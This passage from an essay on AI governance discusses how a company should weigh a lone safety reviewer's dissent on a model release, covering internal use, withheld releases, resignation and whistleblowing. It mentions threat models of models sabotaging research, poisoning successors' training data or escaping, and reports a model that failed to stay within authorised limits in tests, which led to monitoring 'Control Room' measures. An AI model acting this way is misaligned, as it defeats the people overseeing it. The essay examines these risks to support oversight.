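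Anthropic is right to treat internal use as a source of risk. Most of the routes to catastrophe in its 2025 report begin inside an AI developer, with a model that tampers with research, poisons its successors' training data or escapes. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that the company was heavily using an unreleased model, "Model 2", for coding, agentic work and producing data. Anthropic described this as normal research and said it had never intended to release the model. Deciding not to release a model would do little to reduce the risks from that kind of use.

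Employees who want to stop training could make the same argument, because if a model is dangerous even inside the company, that may be a reason not to build it. In its reply, Anthropic explains why holding back a release isn't enough, but doesn't show that its internal safeguards are sufficient. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Staff who disagreed by November may have distrusted those safeguards or seen newer models.

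One compromise is to limit access. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a version in which outsiders would use the most advanced systems through products for businesses, science and mathematics. This would help if the sixth reviewer were worried about misuse by the public, but much less if she thought the model might sabotage the company's own research.

A safety team should therefore ask a dissenter which decision she objects to. Someone with a 30% estimate might accept a month of closely monitored internal testing but reject a public release, or she might want the company to stop using the model immediately. If her colleagues record only that she "opposed the release", they could keep the model internal and think they had dealt with her objection.

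### GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal safety findings sometimes lead a company to hold back a model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its Astra model, in October 2026. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the release after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI acknowledged the delay on 18 November and said it needed more time to bring the model up to its safety standards. OpenAI had also temporarily stopped training some systems and set up a "Control Room" to monitor and halt the computing tasks that models run inside the company.

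This is the clearest recent case of a company giving up a planned release because of what its own testers found. Their evidence concerned a specific behaviour in a specific model, which other people could check, so it was much more useful than a general warning. Unlike the managers before the Challenger launch, OpenAI also didn't insist on proof that a disaster would follow.

OpenAI's decision to wait isn't a clear victory for dissenters, because nobody has said publicly who disagreed, or whether anyone did. The testers, the Safety Advisory Group and Altman may all have read the results and agreed to wait, or a few people may have fought for weeks to stop the release. The company also had reason to be careful after the Hugging Face attack, since another public failure would have been very damaging. The decision shows that test results can outweigh a release date at OpenAI, but not whether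 one unconvinced researcher could delay a release without such results.

### What outsiders can't count

Mills describes her more than two dozen sources as people familiar with the debates, and some of them work outside the two companies. They are not two dozen reviewers who each examined a model and objected to its release. Several could have been describing the same meeting. People who are worried are also more likely to talk to a reporter than people who think the process is working. Without names, readers can't tell whether a source ran the tests or only heard about them.

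Neither company has published a count of objections from its own staff. The Axios story is consistent with either 5% or 60% of the safety staff opposing a release, and those would mean very different things. There is also no public list of objections that turned out to be mistaken, so outsiders can't judge how often the objectors have been right.

The nuclear regulator's panel could at least read all 47 of the agency's cases. An AI company could publish similar figures without revealing anything sensitive: how many reviewers assessed a model, how many objected, and how many still objected when the company made its decision. A year later, it could add what it had learned about each objection.

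### Resigning or speaking out

If the company hears the sixth reviewer's case and releases the model anyway, she could resign, as Leike and Coxon did. Resigning would end her part in something she considers dangerous and show a seriousness that another memo couldn't. She might also do more good elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and continued his research there.

But if she left, the team would lose the person most likely to notice the flaw. The average of the team's estimates would fall from 5.8% to 1%, although nobody had learned anything new about the model. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how the people who care most about an organisation's failings are often the first to leave, leaving fewer people to press for improvements. She would also lose access to the logs, so she could no longer use them to find out if she was wrong.

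People who leave a company aren't necessarily free to speak. When Leike resigned, OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and its paperwork allowed it to cancel the vested equity of those who refused. The company dropped the practice that month, after Vox reported on it.

Public statements are easier to justify when the people at risk have no say in the decision. Outsiders can't ask for an investigation into something they have never heard of, and a public warning may prompt colleagues with separate evidence to come forward. But anyone who speaks out alone is subject to the unilateralist's curse, and the public tends to hear the alarm without the evidence. IBTimes UK reports that after the Axios story one activist called on the companies to "Pull the plug", while others demanded faster action from Congress. They could not have learned from the article how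 likely any particular model was to cause harm.

Representative Greg Casar more usefully suggested that Americans should hear from the employees directly. Legislators or a regulator could question the employees, protect their identities and ask the companies for the underlying records. They could also call researchers who disagreed. This would be slower than talking to a reporter, but it would give the investigators a chance to find out who was right.

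Staff can sometimes disagree in public without leaving. Anthropic's internal reviewers published their criticisms of the 2025 sabotage report under their own names, alongside the report. This requires the company's permission, which was probably easier to grant because the reviewers accepted the report's conclusion. The sixth reviewer could ask to publish her dissent in the same way. If the company will publish "five of our six reviewers put the risk at 1%, and one puts it at 30% for the following reasons", she has less need to resign or talk to the press.

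Her choice should also depend on what the dispute is about. If the executives understand the risk and have decided to accept it, more evidence may not change their decision, and resignation is an honest response. If she and her colleagues disagree about how to interpret the logs, she can probably do more good by staying and pressing for a test. Either way, she should first add a dated note to the release file with her estimate, her reasons and the result that would change her mind, because if she leaves, there may be nobody on the team with a reason to do it for her.
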